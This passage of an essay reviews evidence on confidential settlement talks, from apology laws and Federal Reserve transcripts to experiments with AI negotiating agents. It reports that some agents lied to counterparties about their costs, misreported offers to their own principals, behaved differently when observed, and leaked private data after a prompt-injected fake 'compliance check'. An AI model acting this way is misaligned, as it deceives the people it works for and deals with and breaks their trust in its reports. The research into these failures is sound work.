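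The objection is strongest for an agent that nobody has warned. It may write freely because it doesn't know that a judge could read its messages, and a rule of evidence won't make it more candid. The rule would still protect its principal from the consequences of what it wrote. Researchers have looked for the effects of exposure on central bankers whose words became public and on doctors whose apologies the law protected. Those studies can't settle how an AI agent would behave, because it may respond only to what somebody has told it.

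## What happened when people's words were protected or published

In theory, disputes are harder to settle when a tribunal can read what the parties wrote. This is difficult to check because real settlement talks often leave no record (Robbennolt 2003, *Apologies and Legal Settlement*). The nearest evidence comes from American doctors, whose apologies many states began to keep out of court, and from US central bankers who learned that the public would read what they said in meetings.

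### Apology laws

Robbennolt quotes a lawyer, Bruce Neckers, who represented a woman whose son had died in an accident. The man responsible had wanted to apologize while the son was dying in hospital, but he said his insurer had forbidden it. He eventually apologized in tears, which helped greatly to settle the case. Neckers believed that an apology at the start would have prevented the lawsuit.

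State legislatures passed apology laws to remove this kind of fear. Massachusetts passed the first in 1986, and 36 states had one by January 2009 (Ho and Liu, 2011, *Does Sorry Work?*). Most of the laws cover only healthcare. Unlike Rule 408, they can protect what a doctor says right after an injury, before there is any dispute.

Most of them protect only sympathy, though. If a doctor says "I'm sorry you were hurt, and it was my fault", a partial law like this protects only the first half of the sentence. A full law, such as Connecticut's, also protects the admission of fault. Ho and Liu found one count of five states with full laws and another of eight, because the line between the two types isn't always clear. If partial laws covered late machine parts, the supplier's agent could safely write "we're sorry your production line stopped", but "our system booked the wrong delivery slot" could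 still be used against it.

### Two studies that disagree

Ho and Liu analysed 225,319 malpractice payments from a national database. States passed their laws in different years, so Ho and Liu could compare changes in states with a new law with changes over the same years in states without one. After a law passed, the number of resolved claims that ended in a payment rose by 14–15%, which looks like the opposite of what legislators wanted.

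Ho and Liu argue that the number of paid claims rose because cases were settling sooner. A paid claim took nearly four years to resolve on average, so faster settlement puts more finished cases into the database before the data end. The increase came from cases of major injury or death, which usually take longest. Among the resolved cases, the most serious ones settled 19–20% faster under an apology law, and for about $55,000 to $73,000 less. The number of claims over insignificant injuries fell by about 17%, and delay hardly distorts that figure because those claims settle quickly. In the four states that had passed laws before 2002, the long-run effect on the number of paid claims was close to zero, or possibly negative.

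McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi reached a gloomier conclusion in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). They used eight years of claims from an insurer that covered 90% of the country's physicians in one specialty. Unlike Ho and Liu's database, their data included claims that ended without payment, which are more than half of all claims. For physicians who regularly performed surgery, apology laws didn't substantially change the chance of a claim or the size of payments. For other physicians, the laws raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

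Their explanation is that an apology can tell patients something they didn't know. A patient who wakes from an operation with a new injury can usually guess the cause, but a patient whose physician missed a diagnosis over several years of appointments may not know about the error until the physician apologizes. The patient's lawyer can't use the apology in court but now knows to look for admissible evidence.

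The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Ho and Liu's good results are mostly for serious injuries, and those patients probably already knew that something had gone wrong. McMichael and colleagues looked only at partial laws, while Ho and Liu grouped partial and full laws together after a statistical test found no difference between them. There were so few full laws, most of them only a few years old, that the test could easily have missed a difference.

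McMichael and colleagues have better data on whether patients sue, because Ho and Liu's data include only claims that ended in a payment. McMichael and colleagues' result also makes it less certain that the 14–15% rise came entirely from faster settlement, since some of it could be extra lawsuits. Ho and Liu's data have the advantage of covering every specialty.

Neither team could see whether any doctor had apologized. Ho and Liu assume that doctors apologize more when it is safer, but a doctor who has never heard of the law has no reason to behave differently. Their assumption is also close to what would have to be proved to support premise 1.

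Later work by McMichael is mostly unfavourable to the laws. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2021) examined nineteen years of malpractice insurance premiums and found that apology laws raised them by 10–16%, or about $5,000 a year for a surgeon. Ho and Liu had found almost no significant effect on premiums, but their premium data ended in 2005, when many of the laws were new. The increase for surgeons is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the laws hardly affected claims against them. *The Failure of “Sorry”* (McMichael, 2019) covered more than 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks. If the laws had made doctors feel safer, doctors might have practised less defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatment given mainly to avoid lawsuits. McMichael found no reduction, and patients stayed in hospital longer.

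Some hospitals have done better with programmes in which staff admit errors, investigate them and offer compensation. Ho and Liu cite the University of Michigan's health system, which began such a programme in 2001 and then saw payments per case fall by 47% and the time to settle drop from 20 months to 6. The programme may not account for all of this, because hospitals that volunteer may be unusual and other reforms often begin at the same time. An opinion column on KevinMD (2026) describes a more cautious 2026 review, in which lawsuit rates, costs and settlement times under these programmes either fell or stayed the same. Patients in these programmes got an explanation and often money along with the apology, neither of which an evidence rule can provide.

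### Full, partial and protected apologies

Robbennolt's experiment suggests another reason most apology laws have had disappointing results. She asked 145 university employees to imagine that a cyclist had run into them and broken their arm. In the scenario, the cyclist offered to pay their out-of-pocket costs. Some participants got no apology, some a partial one ("I am so sorry that you were hurt"), and some a full one that added "The accident was all my fault."

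| Apology | Would accept the offer | Unsure | Would reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 5% | 43% |
| Partial | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Full | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

Participants who received a full apology were also less angry and thought the same payment made up better for their injuries. A partial apology was no better than no apology on these ratings. If real patients react the same way, most states have been protecting the kind of apology that does little good.

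These percentages come from only about 60 people, roughly 20 in each row. The other participants also received an apology but were told different things about the law. When Robbennolt analysed all of the roughly 120 people who received an apology, the type of apology no longer made a statistically significant difference to whether they would settle, though a full apology still improved their opinion of the cyclist. The cyclist was also clearly at fault, and people may respond better to a partial apology when blame is uncertain.

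To test the effect of legal protection, Robbennolt had a neighbour in the scenario, who was a lawyer, explain the rule. Some participants learned that a court could use the apology against the cyclist, others that it couldn't, and that the cyclist had known this when apologizing. The rule made no significant difference to settlement or to how sincere the apology seemed. Participants had still noticed the rule, since they thought an unprotected apology was less likely to be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit.

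This is mildly encouraging for protected channels, but with about 40 people per rule, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only the listener, since Robbennolt wrote the cyclist's lines herself, while Premise 1 is mainly about the speaker. A follow-up, *Apologies and Settlement Levers* (Robbennolt, 2006), again varied both the apology and the rule. It found that apologies can make injured people more willing to discuss a settlement, and suggested that the wording and the circumstances matter a lot.

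### The sincerity problem

Critics of protected apologies argue that an apology means little if it carries no risk. The same worry applies to concessions, since a protected concession is less risky to make and the other side may therefore learn less from it.

Suppose admitting the booking error openly would cost the supplier $5,000 on average at a later hearing. A supplier that intends to fix its system and keep the customer expects to gain $8,000 from apologizing. One that intends to do nothing expects to gain only $2,000. Only the first supplier apologizes, so the buyer can take an apology as a sign that the problem will be fixed. If a rule makes the admission inadmissible and its cost falls to zero, both suppliers apologize, and the buyer can't tell them apart. Buyers who realize this will give apologies little weight.

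Protection doesn't always destroy information this way. If an unprotected admission would cost $10,000, neither supplier would make one, so protection removes no signal. The buyer still can't tell from a protected apology which supplier it is dealing with, but the facts in the apology may be useful.

The problem is worst for messages that are convincing only because they are risky to send. A firm offer of $35,000 stays convincing because the supplier has to pay if the buyer accepts. The buyer may be able to check a statement about the delivery slot against the booking log. But an exploratory offer doesn't bind anyone and often can't be checked, and software can send a hundred of them as easily as one. Such offers could therefore lose much of their value once they are safe to make.

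Robbennolt's participants didn't discount the protected apology, but each of them saw only one. A firm that receives protected apologies every week might learn to ignore them. Ho and Liu recognise in their model that apology laws could weaken apologies as signals and so increase litigation, and McMichael suggests that insincere apologies may be one reason for the higher premiums. Nobody has separated this effect from the simpler possibility that apologies alert patients to mistakes.

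### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff prepare the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the archives held full transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and to publish future ones after five years. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

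This gave researchers a record of what people said both before and after they knew that outsiders would read it, which the apology studies lacked. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to analyse what 19 members said at meetings from 1989 to 1997. After the change, members began to give speeches instead of having a conversation in the part of the meeting where they debate interest rates. They used 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions.

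The economy was also in a different phase in those years, and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections. To account for these changes, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans, on the theory that newcomers have more need to build a reputation. Newcomers cut back more than colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. The difference was 34% of the earlier average for statements and 52% for questions. Newcomers also became slightly less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposal.

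Meade and Stasavage (2008) had already used the same event to show that members voiced less dissent once they expected publication. Their study compared the periods before and after 1993, so the result could partly reflect other changes at the time. When Hansen and colleagues applied their newcomer comparison to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, the effect was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. The evidence that members became more scripted is therefore stronger than the evidence that they hid disagreement.

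Publicity also did some good. In the earlier part of the meeting, where members present prepared views on the economy, newcomers' use of numbers rose by about 48% relative to veterans', and they raised a wider range of topics, which suggests that they were preparing more. Their colleagues, including Greenspan, became more likely to take up the newcomers' topics at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. But they measured influence by what members later discussed, which doesn't show whether the ideas were good, and they did not test whether interest-rate decisions improved.

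Some of the frank talk may have moved elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) writes that committee members negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The Federal Reserve's governors, who sit on the committee with the presidents of its regional banks, dissented about 200 times between 1957 and 1993, but 4 times from 1994 to 2013. Publishing the transcripts can't fully explain the drop, because the regional presidents faced the same publicity and dissented 72 times in the later period. Still, settling disagreements before the meeting is much like two managers settling by phone so that their agents have nothing awkward to write down.

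Members of a rate-setting committee share a goal, and the safe choice for them is to go along with the chairman. Negotiators in a dispute make a concession when they go along with the other side, so they are often safer refusing. The finding on conformity therefore doesn't predict whether exposed negotiators would concede more or less. The drop in questions and short exchanges is more relevant, because negotiators use both to find out whether a deal is possible.

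### Confidentiality in mediation

Mediation would be a closer comparison, but there is little direct evidence on what confidentiality adds to it. Mediated cases often settle, but that could be because mediators are skilled or because people who agree to mediation already want to settle. Every state seems to have some mediation privilege, so researchers can't easily find an unprotected group to compare. They could apply Ho and Liu's method to the states that adopted the Uniform Mediation Act at different times, but they would see only which cases settled, because the law that protects the talks also keeps researchers from reading them.

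### What carries over to AI agents

The evidence that depends on people's feelings and careers applies least to AI agents. An apology helped in Robbennolt's experiment partly because it made the injured person less angry. A buyer's agent has not been injured, but its principal may be furious about the late parts and may read the messages. The principal might also doubt that an apology written by software shows that the supplier regrets anything. New committee members became guarded because they had reputations to build, but an agent doesn't have one to build, even if its vendor does.

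The risk of alerting the other side carries over to AI agents much better, because it doesn't depend on anybody's feelings. Suppose the buyer blames the trucking company for the delay, and the supplier has let its agent speak freely because its messages are inadmissible. If the agent explains the booking error to be helpful, the buyer learns that it has a claim against the supplier. The buyer can then ask for the booking log, and the supplier could end up paying for a mistake that nobody had noticed.

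A principal can also tell an AI agent not to apologize, as insurers told doctors, and the agent may follow that order more strictly than a grieving or guilty person would. Protection then helps only if the principal withdraws the order. Dozens of states changed their laws, but these studies don't show how many hospitals and insurers changed what they told doctors to say. An AI agent's orders are in its prompt, so researchers can change them and see whether the offers change.

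## Experiments with AI agents under confidentiality

Premise 2 of the argument for protected channels is that a readable record deters AI agents and their principals as well as people. Researchers can test the part about agents directly by varying what they tell an agent about who can read its messages. The nearest published attempt is *Security awareness in LLM agents*, a March 2026 experiment in which Enrico Bottazzi and Pia Park had agents try to sell an invention. All ten models disclosed at least slightly more, on average, when told that the talks were secret, but none of the agents had a claim to concede.

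### Selling an invention in secret

An inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, and a buyer who has heard the description can use the idea without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows that an inventor with no protection will therefore disclose nothing. The paper proposes that both sides send AI agents into a secure enclave that deletes the talks if they fail, so the inventor's agent can safely describe everything.

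Bottazzi and Park gave an agent an invention to sell and a message from the buyer's agent asking for the full technical details. The agent wrote one reply, which another model compared with a list of the invention's secret details and scored from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (complete disclosure). Ten models each handled ten inventions under four conditions, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 2,000 replies.

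In one condition, the agent learned that it was not in an enclave and that its messages might be "retained, observed, or leaked". In the other three, the researchers told it that it was in an enclave. One of these included no attestation, which is a proof from the enclave's hardware of which program the enclave is running. In the other two, the researchers had the agent request an attestation, which passed in one condition and failed in the other.

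| Mean disclosure score | No enclave | Enclave claimed | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
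| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |

The bare claim raised disclosure by almost half, even though anyone could have typed it and the agent couldn't check it. A passing attestation added little to the average because the models reacted in opposite ways. Seven disclosed more than they had with the claim alone, and three disclosed less. At least half of GPT-4o's replies after a passing attestation contained none of the secret details. The reason is unknown, but any security check may make some models more cautious, whatever its result.

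A failed attestation cut disclosure in every model to well below the level with no enclave. An agent has no protection in either case, so the failure itself seems to have worked as a warning. A false alarm in a protected channel could therefore reduce disclosure more than a valid attestation increases it.

The agents also behaved quite differently from the inventor in the theory, who would disclose nothing without an enclave (a score of 0) and everything inside one (a score of 1). On this scale, 0.3 means naming an approach vaguely, and 0.5 means giving about half the key details. The average agent disclosed something even without an enclave, and withheld more than half of the details inside one.

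The "attestation" was an answer the researchers had written in advance, and no real enclave was involved. They argue that this doesn't matter because a model knows about its surroundings only through the text it receives, and they point out that nobody could have read and scored the replies from a real enclave. That is a reasonable defence for a study of how models react, but it leaves open whether an enclave would keep the secret.

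Two other features make the result harder to apply to settlement talks. Every prompt included a summary of the theory, including why disclosure is safe in an enclave, so a model could score higher just by following that hint. The promised protection was also mainly against the counterparty, which would lose whatever it had learned if the talks failed, whereas Rule 408 mainly limits what a tribunal can consider.

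Disclosing an invention also differs from conceding a claim. The inventor wants the buyer to know how good the invention is and fears only theft. When the supplier raises its offer from $35,000 to $40,000, it gives up $5,000 if the buyer accepts, even if the channel is completely private. An agent that describes an invention freely in an enclave might still refuse to concede on price.

### When privacy made agents cooperate less

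Before the invention experiment, Bottazzi and Park had tried the same idea in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The AI players negotiated either in the usual way or with a guarantee that their discussions of secret pacts would not leak if they failed to agree. Bottazzi and Park expected the guarantee to produce more and stronger alliances, but the players who had it formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages, and played more selfishly.

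Bottazzi and Park report no figures for this trial, but they suspect that the models didn't grasp how well protected they were, which led them to the invention experiment. But it is also possible that the models understood the guarantee and that privacy made cooperation harder.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of AI agents chose whether to contribute to a common effort. They cooperated 59% of the time when they couldn't communicate, 70% when they could only send private messages, and 92% when they could post messages for the whole group. Gemini agents cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with no messages (55.5%). Agents used private messages for side deals and promises that nobody could enforce, whereas they used public messages to set norms that the group then followed.

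Public messages also reduced war between agents in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet agents kept citing the peaceful record so far as if it proved that everyone meant well, at one point celebrating "ten periods of perfect cooperation".

In both experiments, "private" meant hidden from other players, and an operator could still log everything. A dispute between two firms has no other players, so side deals are less of a problem, but the point about promises still applies. If the supplier promises to fix its booking system, the buyer may want a record of that promise that it can show to someone else. A channel could allow for this by protecting the talks but not the signed settlement.

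### What the other side does with candour

If a protected channel does make agents more open, the next question is what the counterparty does with the information. Erdogan and colleagues come close to testing this. They put accurate information about the other side in each agent's prompt, so their experiment shows what happens once agents have this information, but not whether agents would volunteer it.

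The experiments tested ten models in three settings. In trade, two agents swapped goods that each valued differently. In auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller haggled over a single item. The main comparison in trade and auctions was between agents that knew the exact figures and agents that knew only rankings. In trade, they knew how the others ranked the goods, and in auctions, how the traders ranked by value and cost. Exact figures lowered joint gains in trade for GPT-6 Sol and raised them for Claude Sonnet 5, and the other models were just as divided.

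| Setting | Model | Share of possible gains, rankings only | Share of possible gains, exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

The losses came mostly from agents using exact knowledge of what the other side would accept to push for more for themselves. In the trade markets that gave the second agent the most room to do this, GPT-6 Sol agents made more than twice as many counteroffers that raised their own gain but reduced the total. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum total gain, while the first agent's fell by more than 22. In the auctions, sellers asked for more and buyers mostly offered less, so sales that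 would have benefited both sides did not happen. Nine of the ten models did worse with exact figures.

Exact figures were more useful when the deal was complicated. With ten kinds of goods to trade instead of two, they improved the outcome for nine of the ten models. Likewise, if the supplier and the buyer can settle by trading delivery dates, discounts and future orders as well as money, each gains more from knowing what the other cares about.

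The bargaining setting is the most like the parts dispute. In the bargaining setting, the less informed agents knew that some price would suit both sides, and the better informed ones also knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value. Knowing these figures raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93% when the agents had four messages, and Grok 4.7's from 80% to 100% when they had six. The agents in the parts dispute start with the same knowledge as the less informed agents, because any dispute that would put both sides through a hearing has a settlement both would prefer.

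But the deals became lopsided. Erdogan and colleagues score each deal from 0, if one side takes the whole gain, to 1, if the two split it evenly. Grok 4.7's average fell from 0.89 to 0.17. In a parts dispute with a $40,000 loss and a settlement range of $30,000 to $50,000, a score of 0.89 corresponds to settling at about $43,300 or $36,700, and 0.17 to about $49,100 or $30,900.

The researchers count this as a worse result, which is reasonable for a market. In a dispute, a lopsided settlement still saves both firms the cost of a hearing. But the firm that did badly may tell its agent to reveal less next time, especially if only its own agent had been open. When the researchers gave exact figures to the buyers alone in some auctions, the sellers' share of the gains fell in all four models they tried.

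Agents also made false claims to each other. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 turned down an offer of 25 because it was "below my cost", though it had correctly calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The GPT-5.1 buyer believed the claim. Its last offer was 26, which the seller refused even though it would have left both sides better off. A rule that kept this exchange from a tribunal would not have saved the deal, because the buyer needed a way to check the seller's cost.

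### Telling a neutral intermediary instead

A neutral mediator might be able to use exact information without revealing it to someone who will exploit it. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models, on 30 of the trade markets where the second agent had the most room to exploit. A third copy of the model proposed a trade that would maximise the total gain, and the trade went ahead only if both agents accepted. The mediator came close to the best possible result when it had exact figures, whereas agents talking directly did better knowing only each other's rankings than knowing the exact figures.

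With less information, though, direct talks did better than the mediator, because the agents could learn from each other's offers while the mediator had to guess. The mediator also had a different goal from the agents, so the comparison can't show how much of its success came from keeping the figures confidential.

Yang and Nyarko's experiment with 344 people has a similar problem, although its results were impressive. After each treated pair had agreed on the sale of the web domain, the AI intermediary (GPT-4.1) interviewed each side for three minutes and drafted a revised deal. Of the 75 pairs, 65 accepted the revision. Treated participants rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the control group.

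The revised deals contained almost no concessions on the main issue, price, which stayed the same in 73 of the 75 pairs. The intermediary added practical terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of those pairs had included anything besides the price in their own agreement. A competent lawyer with no confidential information could have suggested many of the same terms.

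The control group had no intermediary, so better drafting could account for much of the apparent effect of confidentiality. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that participants may also have been pleased simply because they received attention. The written instructions described an AI that would look for "win-win improvements" and contained no explicit promise to keep answers from the other side. A cleaner test would give both groups the same interview and drafting, but tell only one group that the other side would read its answers.

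Results from earlier software suggest that having the AI intermediary draft the proposal mattered a lot. Yang and Nyarko describe a 2016 study of an online system that also proposed improvements after a deal. Of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement, only 21 reached a better one. That system left the parties to reopen the negotiation themselves, while the AI intermediary gave them a finished proposal to accept or reject.

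The timing of the interviews is probably the most useful idea for settlements, because the price was already fixed and a buyer who admitted to being in a hurry couldn't be charged more. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred. When asked before the auction, 42% recommended it, but 94% of the winners did afterwards. In the parts dispute, the agents could agree on $40,000 first and discuss everything else later. Even without legal protection, the buyer's agent could then mention that the buyer badly needs the next delivery by Friday.

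### Agents that can't keep a secret

Settlement rules are meant to help cautious negotiators, but an agent that reveals too much has the opposite problem. In *Faithful Delegates?*, a fuller account of SovereignNegotiation-Bench, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models negotiated refunds, medical bills, rental deposits and similar matters for a simulated principal.

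The models revealed the worst terms their principal would accept in between 2% and 80% of negotiations. The best and worst performers on other measures both had the 2% rate, while Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B had the 80% rate. One agent opened by offering to settle an internet bill for a credit of $165, then threatened a complaint if the company wouldn't agree "at or above $145", and got $145.

Liu measured the loss from such sentences using a scripted counterparty that offers an agent exactly its limit once it learns that limit. A careful rule-based agent won 70% of the available gain against this counterparty, but won nothing when a sentence stating its limit was added. Adding the sentence to the messages of two language models reduced their share of the available gain by about 30 percentage points in cases where they would otherwise have kept the limit secret and where both versions reached a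 deal. The loss may be smaller against real counterparties, since today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

In 48% of all agreements, the agent had accepted terms below its principal's limit, exceeded its authority or revealed a secret. Some agents could be tricked into much worse breaches. One disclosed its principal's passport number and home address when a counterparty's message contained a fake "compliance check".

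Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025), in *MAGPIE*, tested agents in groups of three to seven on 200 tasks that they could solve if everyone's private facts were known. Giving some agents an explicit list of what to keep secret, with penalties for revealing it, helped less than one might hope.

| Share of private facts leaked | Without explicit instructions | Told what to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
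| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |

Most of these leaks were hints. Under the explicit instructions, GPT-5 agents disclosed 5% of their secrets outright, and agents using the other two models disclosed about 10%. The groups seldom reached agreement, and Claude Opus 4.1 agents never did. Higher leakage tended to go with better solutions to the task. This correlation is consistent with secrecy making deals harder to reach, but doesn't prove it.

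These results complicate premise 2, because a record probably deters an agent mainly through the agent's instructions. If the supplier's agent follows instructions only some of the time, it may admit fault even when told never to. In Liu's tests, adding a checklist of duties to one model's prompt did not significantly change how often it represented its principal faithfully. A more elaborate set of instructions reduced the breaches, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

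So a principal that doesn't trust its agent to keep quiet may need the shield more than one whose agent never leaks. The shield would help by limiting the damage from leaks, and perhaps by making the principal willing to use an agent at all, not by making the agent more forthcoming. The evidence on leaks is also the most likely to become outdated, because Juneja and colleagues used models from 2025 and Liu did not test the strongest commercial ones.

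### Whether agents notice who is watching

A rule about records can affect an agent directly only if the agent responds to information about its audience. Some agents seem to, at least in style. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 sessions in which groups of GPT-5.2 agents debated whether AI is conscious. Some groups learned that university researchers were recording and evaluating them, and others learned that nobody was. This information affected the length of their messages and how varied their vocabulary became over the debate. But the agents had nothing to bargain over, so the experiment didn't test whether being observed changes the offers agents make.

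*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 11,200 negotiations across eight models and seven games. In some negotiations, the agent had only written information about its principal's preferences. In others, it could consult a principal, played by another model, who also had to approve the final deal.

Agents with a principal present bargained harder. They conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games and made five offers on average, compared with about three without one. They also presented flexible preferences as fixed in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3%. In one case the principal had called its target "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Parties with a principal present earned 13.7% more on average.

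The principals in this experiment couldn't read the messages between the agents, so the experiment only superficially resembles the model by Fingleton and Raith, in which agents bargain more aggressively when their principals can watch. The principals saw only what their own agent told them, and in 14% of negotiations the agent misled its principal in some way, for instance by misreporting an offer.

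Pan and colleagues also tried a passive principal, who answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you". The extra earnings disappeared, so they must have come from what the active principals said. Some of the bad behaviour remained, as agents misled even passive principals in about 9% of negotiations. An agent's conduct can therefore change just because somebody is there, but the experiment can't show whether a transcript would have made the agents concede less.

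### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that measures how much AI agents concede after being told that their talks are unlogged or inadmissible. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run, and the parts dispute would make a good test case.

The possible losses and the hearing costs would be the same as before, and only the buyer's agent would know the actual loss. The supplier's agent would have a booking log showing that the delay was the supplier's fault. They would exchange up to ten messages each, and if they failed to settle, a third model would act as the tribunal. Each pair of agents would learn one of the following about their messages, or nothing at all:

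- The tribunal will read them and may rely on them.
- The operators will keep them, but the tribunal will not see them.
- The tribunal will not see them, but other customers with similar claims will be able to.
- The operators will delete them once the dispute is over.

These statements would have to be true, so the tribunal would have to read the messages in some disputes and not in others. They should also be short and neutral, and should not explain why candour is safe, to avoid the hint in Bottazzi and Park's prompts. The counterparty would read every message in every version, so any difference between versions would have to come from the other readers. Some pairs should be told nothing about a record, because mentioning one could itself make an agent cautious, much as a failed attestation did.

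The main outcome would be the share of disputes that settle. Researchers should also record the supplier's highest offer, the size of each concession, and how often the supplier's agent admits the booking error. They should count invented admissions separately, since additional admissions under protection are useful only if they are true. They should track which demands the supplier refuses as well as what the agents offer, because a readable record may affect the talks mainly by making the supplier refuse more often.

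Varying the tribunal's reliability would help to explain any effect. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, the rule matters only if the hearing can fail to reveal the loss, so agents that follow the incentives should respond to the rule only when the tribunal is unreliable. Agents that imitate cautious lawyers would hold back even when the tribunal is reliable. One version of the experiment should allow only one demand, as the model does.

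If the tribunal fails 30% of the time, an experiment would need roughly 100 disputes under each rule to detect the model's predicted gap between 46% and 66% of disputes reaching a hearing. With a more reliable tribunal, the predicted gap is between 54% and 60%, and detecting it would take more than 1,000. That is still feasible, since Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations. The facts should vary, because repeating one dispute a thousand times would mostly measure how agents handle that dispute. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes a testbed built from 330 real civil disputes, which researchers could adapt. They should also report results for each AI model separately, because an average could hide opposite reactions like those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o to a passing attestation.

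These experiments test only the agent, but premise 2 also concerns the principal. To test the principal's role, researchers would need people, ideally managers and lawyers who handle real disputes, to write the agents' instructions. The researchers would tell half of them that a tribunal could read the talks and half that it couldn't, and would tie their pay to the outcome. Each set of instructions would then go to some agents that believe the talks are protected and to others that believe they aren't. If settlements depend on what the writers were told and hardly at all on what the agents believe, the deterrent works through principals, and a shield will help only if principals hear about it and trust it.

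The participants should also go through several disputes in a row and be able to rewrite their agents' instructions after each one, because many people may not think to forbid admissions until a tribunal has quoted one against them.

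## Ways to build a protected channel

Secrecy is harder to guarantee in a real dispute between two firms than in an experiment, where the experimenter can delete the file. The firms' messages pass through other companies' computers, and a court can order anyone with a surviving copy to hand it over. Premise 3 is that a channel can still deliver the protection it promises. The firms could try a contract, an intermediary that takes sealed offers, a secure enclave that deletes failed talks, a cryptographic method called secure multi-party computation, or a log that stays locked until someone shows good reason to open it.

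If each design works as intended, this is what the possible readers can learn:

| Design | Counterparty | Tribunal | Later adversaries | Agent's own principal | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | All messages | The outcome, if it honours the contract | Whatever a court orders | All messages | Whatever the law lets them demand |
| Sealed offers | The outcome | The outcome | The outcome, and any figures the intermediary kept | Its own offer and the outcome | The outcome, and any figures the intermediary kept |
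| Enclave that deletes | The outcome | The outcome | The outcome | The outcome | The outcome |
| Multi-party computation | The outcome | The outcome, and each firm's own figure if ordered | The outcome, and each firm's own figure if ordered | Its own figure and the outcome | The outcome, and each firm's own figure if ordered |
| Sealed log | The outcome, until the log is opened | The outcome, until the log is opened | The outcome, until the log is opened | The outcome, until the log is opened | The outcome, until the log is opened |

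### A contract

The cheapest design is a contract that marks certain messages as settlement talk. The two firms agree on when the talks begin, for example when either agent sends a notice naming the claim. The agents then bargain in a separate thread, which neither firm may show to a tribunal or an outsider except to prove the settlement itself. A firm that receives a subpoena (an order to hand over evidence) must warn the other firm in time for it to object.

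A contract between the two firms can fill some of the gaps in Rule 408. It can cover the message the supplier sent on Monday about the delivery slot, before there was a dispute, though a judge might refuse to exclude important evidence just because the parties had agreed to. A contract is more useful in arbitration, where one extra clause in the terms that principals sign under Stone's dispute protocol would stop a panel from considering the supplier's $35,000 offer. Both firms keep every message, so if the contract makes an exception for threats, either firm could still prove that the other had threatened it.

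But the next customer with late parts hasn't signed the agreement, so it can subpoena the messages from either firm. A judge who reads the discovery rules as Bibas did will probably order the firm to produce them, whatever the two firms promised each other. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(e) sets a similar limit for privileged material, where an agreement about the effect of disclosure binds only the parties who made it unless a court puts it into an order.

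A contract also works only after the damage is done. *NDAI Agreements* criticizes non-disclosure agreements in general on this ground, because the injured party has to detect the leak, gather evidence, sue and show harm. The supplier may never find out that a leak prompted its next customer's question about the booking system. With a fixed penalty for leaking, the supplier wouldn't have to prove how much the leak cost, but it would still have to prove that the buyer was the source.

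### Sealed offers

A neutral intermediary can hide offers from the counterparty too. Miller and Gertner (1994) proposed in *Settlement Escrows* that each side secretly send one figure to a neutral agent, such as the clerk of the court. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, the case settles at the midpoint. Otherwise the intermediary reveals nothing, including whether the other side sent a figure.

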